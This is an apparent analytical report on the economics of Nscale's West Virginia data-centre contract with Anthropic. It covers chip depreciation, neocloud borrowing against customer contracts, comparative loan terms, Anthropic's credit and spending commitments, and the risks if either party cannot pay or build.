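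The return also depends on which explanation of the $5.8 billion gap is right. If the extra money is for the shared power plant and other lasting infrastructure, Nscale will have spent about $14 billion on assets that could still be worth $11 billion after six years, and its return would be between 10% and 11%. If Nvidia's racks cost more than the plan assumed, the lasting assets would still be worth only $6.5 billion, and the return would be about 8%.

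An accounting value of 80% doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay that much. The building will need a new customer in 2033 or 2034, and its cooling and wiring may need expensive changes to suit the chips of that time. The power plant was built for the campus, and without a large grid connection it would have few other buyers for its electricity. If demand for computing falls, the building, plant and chips will all lose value.

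### How long AI chips earn money

AI chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work with the same power. An old chip can still work but rent for much less. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a Vera Rubin GPU and its share of the other equipment use about 25 cents of electricity an hour. If the GPU can be rented for $1 an hour, it's still worth running in a building that would otherwise be empty.

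In a full building, the owner must also consider what newer chips could earn in the same space. Suppose that in 2033 a new generation costs as much per megawatt as Vera Rubin does in the Monarch plan and brings in as much as Anthropic pays. After paying for the new chips over six years at 8% interest, Nscale would have about $8.7 million per megawatt-year left before running costs. To match that, the old GPUs would have to rent for about $3.10 an hour, more than half of what Anthropic pays for them new. The power shortage that makes Monarch valuable therefore also gives Nscale a reason to replace its chips early, perhaps selling the old ones to someone with spare space.

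The GPUs could still bring in some money after the contract ends. If the 146,500 GPUs rented for $1 an hour each for two more years, at a 75% margin, they would earn about $1.9 billion, or 12% of what they cost under the Monarch plan.

Companies disagree about how long such equipment will last. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years, while Nebius used four in 2025. Early that year Meta lengthened the period for most of its servers to five and a half years, which raised its reported profit. Within weeks Amazon said it was shortening the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster.

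The dispute became public in November 2025, when the investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits. He argued that Nvidia releases new chips too often for a five- or six-year life to be realistic, and that two to three years would be closer. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joked in March 2025 that once Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, nobody would take the previous generation even for free.

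Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that its A100 chips from 2020 were still heavily used. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said in November 2025 that all of his company's A100s were booked. He added that when a contract for a group of H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

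The market in 2026 has so far supported Intrator's view. In August he said prices for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips were "setting new highs" and older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also noted that worries about the lifespan of older chips had made some investors less keen on CoreWeave. If AI chips normally lasted only two or three years, the A100s would have stopped earning money long before 2025.

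But Intrator has an obvious interest in this argument, and his evidence comes from a shortage. Current rental prices can't show what a Vera Rubin GPU will earn in 2034. H100 rental prices fell steeply between 2023 and 2025, when supply was catching up, so their recovery in 2026 could reverse. The A100s also come from a time when companies bought far fewer AI chips. If the many more chips bought in 2025 and 2026 all come off contract in the early 2030s, their owners will compete for customers with one another as well as with newer chips.

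The dispute has little effect on cash from the Anthropic contract during the first six years, because Anthropic has to pay for the chips whether or not better ones are available. It mainly affects the chips' residual value. A supplier with shorter contracts is more exposed, because if it spreads the cost of its chips over six years but rents them out for three, it's counting on finding another customer for the remaining three.

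The choice of depreciation period can greatly affect reported profit. A company that spreads the cost of $10 billion of new chips over six years charges about $417 million a quarter. Over four years, it would charge $625 million. The extra $208 million would have wiped out CoreWeave's operating income in the third quarter of 2026, and CoreWeave has far more than $10 billion of chips.

### Margins at CoreWeave and Nebius

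CoreWeave's operating income that quarter was $207 million on revenue of $3.66 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. That is a margin of just under 6%. It is calculated after depreciation, while Nscale's illustrative 75% is not, which largely explains the gap. Interest cost CoreWeave another $846 million, about four times its operating income, and it made a net loss of $709 million.

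A year earlier, CoreWeave had an operating margin of 4% and net interest expense of $311 million (CoreWeave, 2025). Interest was about 23% of revenue in both quarters, so CoreWeave's debt hasn't yet become easier to carry, even though its revenue has almost tripled. This is partly because it keeps borrowing for data centres that don't earn anything yet. It plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion. It expects to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

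Nebius is smaller and was investing even more heavily for its size. In February 2026 it forecast revenue of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion for the year and capital spending about five to six times as high, at $16 billion to $20 billion. It expected adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of about 40% of revenue. That is well below the margin in Nscale's illustration, but Nebius was also paying for sites and staff before most of its revenue arrived, and it had not yet started supplying Meta's dedicated Vera Rubin capacity.

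CoreWeave expects to end 2026 with more than 1.85 gigawatts of active power and revenue running at $20 billion to $21 billion a year, EconoTimes reports. That is about $11 million per megawatt-year, two thirds of the price Anthropic pays. CoreWeave had roughly 850 megawatts at the start of the year, so it is adding about 1 gigawatt for $38 billion, or $38 million per megawatt, though some of that spending is for capacity that will open in 2027. The cost per megawatt is close to the Monarch plan's cost for chips alone, which makes sense because CoreWeave leases most of its buildings.

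Comparing the two companies requires subtracting CoreWeave's rent from its revenue. Applied Digital expects CoreWeave to pay about $11 billion in rent over roughly 15 years for 400 megawatts at Ellendale, or $1.8 million per megawatt-year. If that is typical, CoreWeave keeps a little over $9 million per megawatt-year after rent, or about 24 cents a year for each dollar it invests. Nscale would get $16.2 million per megawatt-year on an investment of $65.2 million per megawatt, or about 25 cents a year per dollar.

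By this rough measure, Anthropic's high price gives Nscale no better return than CoreWeave gets from its cheaper capacity, so the cost of the whole campus could explain more of the price than the power plant alone does. The planning cost and the November figure differ by $12.6 million per megawatt. Recovering that difference over six years at 8% interest would take about $2.7 million a year for each megawatt, more than half of the $4.8 million gap between what Anthropic and Nscale's other customers pay. If the increase comes from Nvidia's prices, Nscale's other Vera Rubin sites will cost more too, but the customers at those sites agreed to lower prices before August.

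## What happens if the customer cannot pay

Nscale needs at least $30 billion for the Anthropic project and had revenue of only $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. Few lenders would provide much of that money based on Nscale's own business. They lend mainly against the customer's promise to pay, so the interest rate depends heavily on who the customer is.

### How a neocloud borrows against a contract

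Neoclouds mostly borrow through delayed-draw term loans. The neocloud sets up a separate company that owns the chips, holds the customer contract and takes out the loan. That company draws the money in stages as the equipment is installed, so it doesn't pay interest on money it doesn't need yet. For example, CoreWeave's March 2026 loan starts at about $7.5 billion and can grow to $8.5 billion as the equipment reaches steady operation, according to Converge Digest.

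The customer typically pays into an account that the lenders control. Running costs come out first, because the machines only earn money while they are running. Interest and repayments come next, and the neocloud gets whatever is left. The lenders want their money back before the customer contract ends, so they don't have to rely on the value of old chips. A $3.1 billion loan that CoreWeave (2026) announced in May runs for about five and a half years.

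If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take over the chips and the contract. The loan terms determine whether they can also claim against the neocloud itself. CoreWeave described its March loan as non-recourse, which means the lenders generally can't. But CoreWeave guaranteed a $2.6 billion loan in August, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), so its other assets are at risk too.

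Lenders also limit the size of the loan. The August loan requires the borrower's cash after running costs to be at least 1.35 times its interest and repayments. At a 75% margin, the Anthropic contract would bring in about $5.6 billion a year after running costs, so Nscale could pay lenders at most $4.1 billion a year under the same rule. At 8% interest, that would repay a loan of about $19 billion over six years.

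The Meta loan suggests a similar figure. CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against contracts worth at least $19 billion, which is at most 45% of their value. The same percentage of Anthropic's $44.6 billion contract is $20 billion. Both figures are below the $24 billion used earlier to illustrate how borrowing affects Nscale's shareholders. Nscale would have to raise $10 billion or more from other sources.

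### What two percentage points cost

If Nscale could borrow the whole $30 billion, an interest rate of 8% instead of 6% would cost it an extra $600 million in the first year. The difference shrinks as Nscale repays the loan. With equal annual payments over six years:

at 6%: $6.10 billion a year, or $36.6 billion in total

at 8%: $6.49 billion a year, or $38.9 billion in total

The two percentage points cost $2.3 billion over the life of the loan. That is about $0.8 million per megawatt-year, or 5% of Anthropic's price.

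### What lenders have charged

CoreWeave's loans show how much the customer can matter. Contracts with Meta back the $8.5 billion loan, which Moody's rated A3 and Morningstar DBRS rated A (low). Both ratings are investment grade, the category for borrowers that agencies consider unlikely to default. Many insurers and pension funds can buy little debt below that level. According to Converge Digest, the interest rate is about 5.9% on the fixed part of the loan and 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark based on overnight loans secured on US government bonds, on the rest.

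The $3.1 billion loan in May was for two large customers without investment-grade ratings, which CoreWeave did not name. Moody's rated the loan Ba2, two steps below investment grade, and Fitch rated it BB+, one step below. CoreWeave pays SOFR plus 4.50 points, which is 2.25 points more than on the Meta loan. Adding the same 2.25 points to the Meta loan's fixed rate would bring it to a little over 8%. Some of the difference could have causes other than the customers' credit, since CoreWeave sold the May loan two months after the Meta loan and to a wider group of investors. The August loan got the same ratings as the May loan and also cost more than the Meta loan.

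Even the Meta loan has a lower rating than Meta. The loan is rated A3, three steps below the Aa3 that Moody's gave Meta when Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. Lenders who fully trust Meta to pay still depend on CoreWeave to supply working machines.

Nebius said in September 2025 that it would fund the capacity for Microsoft partly with debt secured on its Microsoft contract, and that Microsoft's credit would improve the terms of that debt. It is unclear whether Nebius has also borrowed against its Meta contracts. It has also raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. These notes depend more on Nebius's prospects than on one customer.

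Both of Nscale's August loans have investment-grade ratings, but Nscale did not disclose the customers or the interest rates. Microsoft is probably the customer behind the $1.85 billion loan for Ward County, Texas. Microsoft's October 2025 order includes a Texas campus that Nscale leases from Ionic Digital, a former Bitcoin miner whose site is in Ward County.

The loan covers only part of the cost of the Ward County site. At the Monarch plan's $34.8 million per megawatt, chips for 275 megawatts would cost about $9.6 billion, five times the loan. Nscale must be paying for the rest another way, perhaps with advance payments from Microsoft, as IREN did.

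The customer behind the $1.2 billion loan for Madison, North Carolina, is harder to identify. WhiteFiber, which owns the site, announced in December 2025 that Nscale would lease 40 megawatts there for ten years for about $865 million. Nvidia backs $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations, nearly the same amount, so its guarantee is probably for this building. The guarantee would cover the rent owed to WhiteFiber but wouldn't repay a loan for chips. The loan's rating suggests that the customer has strong credit. Microsoft is the most likely candidate, but only because it accounts for most of Nscale's contracts apart from Anthropic's.

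### What lenders charge for Anthropic's credit

Investors demanded a higher return for taking on Anthropic's credit risk in the $35 billion deal that financed its Google-designed chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed most of the debt, and that part pays 5.75%. The remaining $4.4 billion or so depends on Anthropic's own ability to pay and yields about 8.5%, according to 许 in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*.

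The gap of 2.75 points slightly overstates the extra interest investors charge for Anthropic's credit risk. The $4.4 billion is junior debt, which is repaid after the senior debt, so investors would want a higher rate on it whoever the customer was. Still, both rates come from the same deal for the same chips, so the gap is better evidence than a comparison between separate loans.

In June, KBRA, a smaller rating agency, rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, for this deal. Anthropic provided its revenue and adjusted operating income but not its free cash flow, so the analysts used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

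| Loan | Amount | Whose credit supports it | Rating | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave, March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Meta | A3 / A (low) | About 5.9% fixed, or SOFR + 2.25 points |
| CoreWeave, May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Two customers below investment grade | Ba2 / BB+ | SOFR + 4.50 points |
| CoreWeave, August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Customers not identified; CoreWeave guarantee | Ba2 / BB+ | Wider margin than in March |
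| Anthropic's chips, senior | About $30.6 billion | Broadcom | Investment grade | 5.75% |
| Anthropic's chips, junior | About $4.4 billion | Anthropic | BB+ | About 8.5% |
| Nscale, Ward County | Up to $1.85 billion | Probably Microsoft | Investment grade | Not published |
| Nscale, Madison | Up to $1.2 billion | Unknown | Investment grade | Not published |

### Meta's finances

Meta can pay Nebius and CoreWeave from the cash its advertising business produces. In 2025 it had revenue of about $201 billion and operating cash flow of about $116 billion. Its firm 2026 commitments to the two companies come to roughly $6 billion a year, about 5% of that cash flow.

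However, Meta's capital spending is rising quickly. It was about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. That could use up a year's operating cash flow at the 2025 level. At the end of 2025, Meta had about $59 billion of long-term debt and $82 billion in cash and securities.

Some of Meta's obligations are outside those debt figures. For its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, Meta set up a separate company that is 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl, and that company raised nearly $30 billion in debt and equity, according to The Information. Still, only an extraordinary collapse would leave Meta unable to pay Nebius or CoreWeave. A more realistic risk for them is that Meta builds enough capacity of its own and doesn't renew its contracts.

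### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala). In the first half of 2026, revenue rose to $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion and took in $3.93 billion in cash from operations, according to the prospectus figures in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

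The same prospectus reports a loss of $80 billion for those six months, but that figure is a poor measure of Anthropic's ability to pay. Most of the loss comes from notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, more than in the whole first half, and its adjusted operating profit was $2.46 billion, according to 中财网's *Anthropic收入暴增12倍 债务评级恐落垃圾债区间* (2026).

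Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that trading began on 19 November at a company value of about $1.5 trillion. International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) puts the money raised at $81.3 billion, while Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) gives $93.5 billion plus a $26 billion private placement. The $93.5 billion probably includes shares sold under the banks' option to sell extra shares, since it is 15% more than $81.3 billion and 15% is the usual size of that option.

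Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. With the share sales, it would have about $266 billion.

### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

In September The Information reported that Anthropic had signed $517 billion of computing deals in 11 months. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) describes a draft prospectus with a similar figure, $518 billion. The first public record is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Tully counts $630 billion in seven large contracts in that filing, of which $441 billion (70%) is non-cancellable.

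Anthropic's final prospectus gives a broader total of $900.9 billion in commitments, so the $517 billion figure is out of date. According to Radar Digital, about $186.2 billion of the total is subject to conditions or rights to end the contracts. The Nscale contract makes up about 5% of it.

Anthropic's payments run until 2045, although one fund manager told the Wall Street Journal that the company had committed to spending $900 billion over the next two years. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the larger sum includes the smaller one, the payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

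Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to about $68 billion a year. If revenue stays at that rate and everything other than these commitments costs $20 billion a year, by the end of 2030 Anthropic would have spent about $248 billion more than it earned, which is nearly all of the $266 billion. The Nscale contract would still have about three years to run.

That deliberately harsh scenario assumes that Anthropic stops growing immediately, can't end any of its contracts and raises no more money. Verdict cites earlier reports that Anthropic expected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion by 2028, which would easily cover the average bill. Anthropic can therefore almost certainly pay Nscale in the first year or two, but its ability to pay in 2032 depends on future growth.

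### If the payments stop

A customer that could not pay would probably try to renegotiate first. In an American bankruptcy, a company can keep the contracts it wants and reject the others. If Anthropic rejected the Nscale contract, Nscale could claim damages, but it would generally have to share the available money with Anthropic's other unsecured creditors.

Anthropic would need computing power to keep operating, so it would keep the contracts with good prices. It would have the most reason to reject the Nscale contract if similar chips had become much cheaper to rent. Nscale would then lose its customer at a time when a new one would pay far less.

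Suppose Nscale had borrowed $19 billion at 8% and Anthropic stopped paying after three years. Nscale would still owe about $10.6 billion. The 1.35 ratio protects the lenders by leaving enough margin for Nscale to keep up its loan payments if the new rent was up to 19% lower, assuming it found a new customer immediately and its running costs stayed the same.

If the rent fell by half, Nscale would have $1.9 billion a year to pay its lenders but would owe them $4.1 billion a year. By the end of the sixth year, the unpaid amount, with interest, would be about $7.4 billion. The building and power plant could be worth about $6.5 billion by then if they lost value slowly, so the lenders might get most of their money back. But such a large fall in rent would probably reduce the building's value too.

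Nscale's shareholders would lose first. They would receive nothing from a new customer until Nscale had caught up on its loan payments, and they could also lose the building. CoreWeave leases most of its buildings, so a lender to it might be able to claim only the chips and the remaining contract.

### Is Anthropic's credit the reason for its price?

Anthropic pays about $4.8 million more per megawatt-year than Nscale's other customers, mainly Microsoft. Higher interest for credit risk alone explains less than a fifth of that gap, since two extra percentage points on the full $30 billion add only $0.8 million per megawatt-year.

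A weak customer raises the supplier's costs in other ways. Lenders may provide less money, and shareholders may want a higher return on the rest. Suppose lenders would provide 75% of the $30 billion at 6% for a strong customer, with shareholders wanting 15% a year, but only 65% at 8% for a weaker one, with shareholders wanting 20%. To recover the whole cost over six years, the supplier would need about $6.6 billion a year from the strong customer and $7.4 billion from the weaker one, before running costs. The difference is about $1.8 million per megawatt-year, a little over a third of the price gap.

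The shares and returns in this example are assumptions, but credit risk would explain the whole gap only if it raised Nscale's financing cost for the entire project from 6% to almost 17%. Investors in Anthropic's junior debt accepted a return of about 8.5%.

Credit probably explains part of Anthropic's price, but the larger part must come from something else, such as a shortage of computing capacity or the higher cost of the West Virginia campus. Nscale may also have charged extra for uncertainty about Anthropic's finances, because Anthropic had not published its accounts when it signed in August. A calculation based on interest rates would not include that extra charge.

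The best test of whether credit risk explains Anthropic's high price would be the price Microsoft discussed in March for the same type of chips at the same campus. If Microsoft was offered about $15 million per megawatt-year, credit risk could explain very little. If it was offered $12 million, credit risk could explain more, though prices also rose in the five months before Anthropic signed. Neither company has published the figure. A deposit or guarantee from Anthropic would also make credit risk a weaker explanation, because it would reduce Nscale's exposure.

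### The case that Anthropic is a sound customer

Some investors think Anthropic deserves an investment-grade rating. Tony Trzcinka, a bond manager at Impax Asset Management, said its current debt would support one (董, 2026, *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”*). He added that the rating agencies would also consider its payment commitments, short history and circular relationships with suppliers. At the end of June, Anthropic had only $6.2 billion of debt, all in convertible notes owed to Amazon. But its commitments under leases that had not yet begun had risen from about $50 billion to $321 billion in six months.

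SpaceX offers a precedent. Reuters reported that Moody's, Fitch and S&P all rated it investment grade in June, shortly after its listing and despite its costly AI plans. But SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses, while Anthropic depends on AI alone. 董 notes that the price of SpaceX's first $25 billion of investment-grade bonds fell soon after it sold them, which may make investors more cautious about Anthropic's bonds.

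Bankers for Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing for quick investment-grade ratings in September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026). The three largest agencies had not rated Anthropic by 23 November, and managers of large bond funds expected a rating in the BB range. KBRA and Morningstar DBRS have given BB-range ratings to $18 billion of junior debt for Anthropic's next purchase of chips, according to 中财网, but those ratings apply only to that project.

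An investment-grade rating would help Anthropic directly. On its $15 billion credit line, Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage points above the benchmark rate with an A rating and 1.25 points with BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. An investment-grade rating for Anthropic might also help Nscale borrow against their contract. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected more neoclouds to get investment-grade loans if they had take-or-pay contracts with credible AI companies or large cloud companies.

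The argument from growth is strong for the next two years but weaker for a six-year contract that starts in late 2027 or 2028. Anthropic made $11.6 billion in sales in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on computing, whereas in late 2025 its computing cost more than its sales. But as Kahn pointed out, Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while most of its computing bills are fixed.

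### A few buyers for everyone

All three neoclouds depend on a few customers. Microsoft and Anthropic make up about 85% of Nscale's contracts. 李 cites a Bloomberg estimate from March that Microsoft and Meta together accounted for about half of Nebius's annual revenue. Microsoft alone provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

This concentration makes borrowing easier while the customers are financially strong, because a lender has to assess only one or two companies. It also gives the customers bargaining power when contracts end. If Microsoft left CoreWeave or Nscale, the supplier would need several ordinary customers to replace it, and they would probably want shorter contracts, which lenders value less.

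Having Microsoft as a second customer protects Nscale less than having one from an unrelated industry would, because Microsoft's need for computing depends partly on Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which rents capacity from neoclouds. If Anthropic ran short of money, Microsoft would still have to pay Nscale, but it would have less reason to sign new contracts.

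Semafor reported that concern about borrowing by large technology companies was growing in September. Some of the risk comes from suppliers that lend to their customers or guarantee those customers' debts, the kind of circular relationship that Trzcinka mentioned.

Broadcom supplies Anthropic's chips and guarantees most of the $35 billion that paid for the first batch. The next deal includes a proposed $42 billion of senior debt, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026), which also relies on Broadcom's credit. Anthropic may borrow up to another $42 billion through convertible notes to pay Broadcom for leasing the chips. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom could lose money on the guarantees and the notes, as well as one of its largest buyers.

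Nvidia has the same exposure on a smaller scale, because it owns shares in Nscale and supplies its chips. In September it also joined a $3.1 billion Nscale financing, which included $1 billion of convertible notes or non-voting shares. If Anthropic stopped paying Nscale, Nvidia's investment would lose value and its chip sales could fall at the same time.

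## What happens if the supplier cannot build

Apart from any deposit, Anthropic owes Nscale nothing until machines are working in West Virginia. In early December 2026, Nscale still had to raise the money to build them. It needs at least $30 billion for the Anthropic project, and when it filed for its listing in September, no lender or investor had made a binding commitment to provide any of it.

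### Nscale's finances

Nscale expects a net loss of $1.69 billion for the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $307.5 million, up from $21.3 million a year earlier, according to preliminary figures reported by Dina. The third quarter accounts for about $167 million of the revenue and $670 million of the loss.

Day-to-day operations explain only a small part of these losses. Based on the figures in Rijo, Nscale's cost of revenue and product development exceeded its revenue by about $100 million in the first half of the year, while its net loss was $1.02 billion. The rest must come from items such as depreciation, head-office costs and accounting charges, some of which use no cash.

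Nscale's debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. The two chip loans it closed in August and the convertible financing it had received by 25 September add up to about $5.4 billion, almost exactly the increase. But they account for the increase only if Nscale drew nearly all of the chip loans within a month, which is unusual for loans that lenders pay out in stages, so it may have borrowed elsewhere too.

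Little of this money is clearly for Anthropic. The chip loans are for sites in Texas and North Carolina. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Considers Billions in Credit Backing for Nscale’s Anthropic Center* (2026) reports that Nscale did not say whether the convertible financing would help pay for the Anthropic contracts.

In November Nscale also told investors it would need more funding in 2027. It had previously said its existing resources would last at least 12 months, Eastmoney reports. Its chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the company goes public.

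### The delayed listing

Nscale had planned to list in New York in 2026. On 10 November, *Nscale prüft eine Verschiebung des Börsengangs auf 2027* (Dobler, 2026) cited a Telegraph report that the company was considering a delay until 2027. By early December, Nscale was aiming for the first quarter of 2027, most likely March, though the date could still move. Investors had become less confident about AI data centres, and the shares of CoreWeave and Nebius had fallen sharply in November.

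Nscale's managers had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. That is only 10% to 30% more than the $14.6 billion valuation at which Nscale raised money in March, although its contracts have nearly tripled in value since the end of 2025. Investors evidently doubt that Nscale will collect much of the $105.8 billion in contracts it has signed, or expect those contracts to earn little profit.

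Nscale's listing would not cover the cost of building for Anthropic. If Nscale sold 15% of its shares at the valuation investors suggested, it would raise $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion, less than a tenth of what it needs. It has also said only broadly how it would use the money, listing data centre projects, technology and operating expenses.

The listing matters mainly because it would make borrowing easier. On the terms CoreWeave got in August, lenders might provide about $19 billion against Anthropic's payments, leaving Nscale about $11 billion short. That shortfall is more than half of investors' valuation of the company, so Nscale could hardly raise it by selling shares alone.

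### Nscale's delivery record

Nscale had about $6.4 billion of active contracts in mid-November, or 6% of its total, up from $2.6 billion at the end of August. Over the same period, it doubled its active GPUs to 50,000 and went from five working sites to seven, according to ServerNews.

That is a good quarter for a company of its size, but Nscale will have to deliver GPUs much faster to fulfil its contracts. At 10,000 GPUs a month, the remaining 411,000 would take until the spring of 2030. The Anthropic building alone would take about 15 months. Deliveries tend to come in large batches, so an average over ten weeks is only a rough guide.

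Construction problems in Britain and Norway contributed to the delay of Nscale's stock market listing, according to Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026). Nscale's main British site, at Loughton in Essex, was due to open in the last quarter of 2026 with 23,000 GPUs, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. It is unclear whether Loughton is one of the affected sites.

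The schedule in West Virginia is tight too. Computer Weekly puts the usual time for building a data centre on a fixed site at 24 to 36 months. Nscale announced in March 2026 that it was buying the campus, so at that pace the building would open between March 2028 and March 2029. The first half of 2028 is possible if the work goes well, but late 2027 would be unusually fast. Nscale also owns a company that makes modular data centres, which arrive in prefabricated units, take only months and could bring the first machines online earlier.

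### Anthropic's right to leave

Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale does not arrange the financing by a set deadline, according to *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026). It can also leave if the project does not start on time. 李 reports that the contract sets strict standards for keeping the capacity available once it is running, and that Nscale could lose the contract if it misses them. It is unclear when the financing deadline is or how long a delay Anthropic must accept.

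If Nscale misses a deadline, the contract continues unless Anthropic chooses to end it. If computing has become cheaper by then, Anthropic can leave or ask for a lower price. If computing has become more expensive, Anthropic can give Nscale more time and keep the old price. This puts Nscale at a disadvantage, because the contract is least certain when Nscale most needs it as collateral for a loan.

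Before they commit $19 billion, lenders will want to know that Anthropic cannot leave the contract, while Anthropic wants to see the loan before it gives up its right to leave. Companies usually solve this by signing everything on the same day. Once the money is committed, the financing deadline no longer matters, and lenders need to worry only about construction delays and availability.

Anthropic already has a similar choice with Lambda, an American neocloud. It can end their $34.9 billion contract because Lambda missed a lease deadline, the analyst Nick Patience wrote on 19 November. Together, the Lambda and Nscale contracts are worth $79.5 billion, or about 9% of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing.

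### Customers who left

In April, OpenAI dropped its plans to use Nscale sites in Norway and Britain for Stargate, its programme of giant data centres. Microsoft also left Nscale's West Virginia campus after signing a letter of intent, so large customers gave up three Nscale projects within a few months.

In all three cases the customer left before the capacity existed, when leaving was cheapest. Replacement customers came forward each time, but Nscale might not find any when computing is plentiful. It is also unclear how firmly OpenAI had committed.

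### If the financing fails before construction

If Nscale cannot raise the money and Anthropic leaves, Nscale loses 42% of its contracts by value and some of what it has spent preparing the site. Its shareholders bear that loss first, but the holders of its convertible notes, including Nvidia, could also lose money.

Nscale would still own a site with permission to generate its own power, which other companies have wanted. *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that both companies discussed renting the capacity that went to Anthropic. Either would be a safer customer than Anthropic, which would make the building easier to finance.

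But the new customer would have to pay nearly as much as Anthropic. At the $11.3 million to $11.8 million per megawatt-year that Nscale's other customers pay, 460 megawatts would bring in $31 billion to $33 billion over six years. That barely covers the project's $30 billion cost, before fuel, staff or interest. Nscale could not afford to build at that price unless it cut its costs or expected the site to be worth a lot afterwards.

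Anthropic would lose the capacity but owe nothing for it. 22V Research (2026) estimates that Anthropic would bring in $45 billion a year from 2 gigawatts, assuming it uses 60% of that capacity and sells half of the output for $1.75 per million tokens, the short pieces of text used to measure AI usage. At the same revenue per megawatt, Anthropic would have sales of about $10 billion a year from the Nscale building.

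A second scenario from 22V Research, which assumes lower token prices and more productive chips, implies sales of about $13 billion a year from 460 megawatts. Anthropic's second-quarter results imply a little more. The company made about $2.07 in sales for each dollar it spent on computing, so at that rate $7.5 billion of computing would support about $15.5 billion in sales.

A year without the building could therefore cost Anthropic $10 billion to $15 billion in sales while saving it $7.5 billion in rent, for a net loss of roughly $3 billion to $8 billion. These figures are averages, and a company short of computing capacity would cut its least profitable uses first, so the true loss could be smaller. It could also be larger if customers switched to a competitor and stayed.

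Anthropic has already had trouble meeting demand. Strain on its infrastructure earlier in 2026 made Claude less reliable at busy times, according to Channel Insider. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of those limits come from the plans customers chose, so the survey measures more than a shortage of chips.

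Without enough capacity, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer computing elsewhere, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. If short-term computing cost 50% more than Nscale's, replacing the building's capacity for a year would cost about $11.2 billion, $3.7 billion more than under the Nscale contract. The replacement would be worth buying if it brought in $13 billion in sales, but not $10 billion.

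A new long-term contract would probably cost about as much as the Nscale contract. 22V Research puts the recent price of Vera Rubin capacity at about $16 million per megawatt-year at both Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic therefore seems to pay the same price at another supplier's sites, so the cost of the West Virginia campus is a weaker explanation for the Nscale price.

### When Anthropic could lose money

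Anthropic would have money at risk if it had paid Nscale in advance. Suppose it had paid a tenth of the contract, $4.5 billion, and Nscale became insolvent before delivering anything. Without security for the deposit, Anthropic would have to share Nscale's remaining assets with other creditors. If they recovered 30% of what they were owed, Anthropic would lose about $3.2 billion as well as the computing capacity it had ordered.

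It is unclear whether Anthropic has paid a deposit. A very large one is unlikely, since Nscale still needs at least $30 billion for the project. But Anthropic may be tempted to help now that it has raised so much money from its own listing. For example, it could lend Nscale the missing $11 billion, which would make the building more likely to open. Anthropic would then lose much more money if the project failed anyway.

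### If the chips arrive a year late

Nscale depends on Nvidia to deliver the Vera Rubin racks on time. According to 李, Nscale warns in its filing that a close relationship with Nvidia does not remove the risk of late deliveries. Dina reports that in the November version, Nscale adds that Nvidia does not have to put it ahead of other buyers, charge it less or supply it with new chips early.

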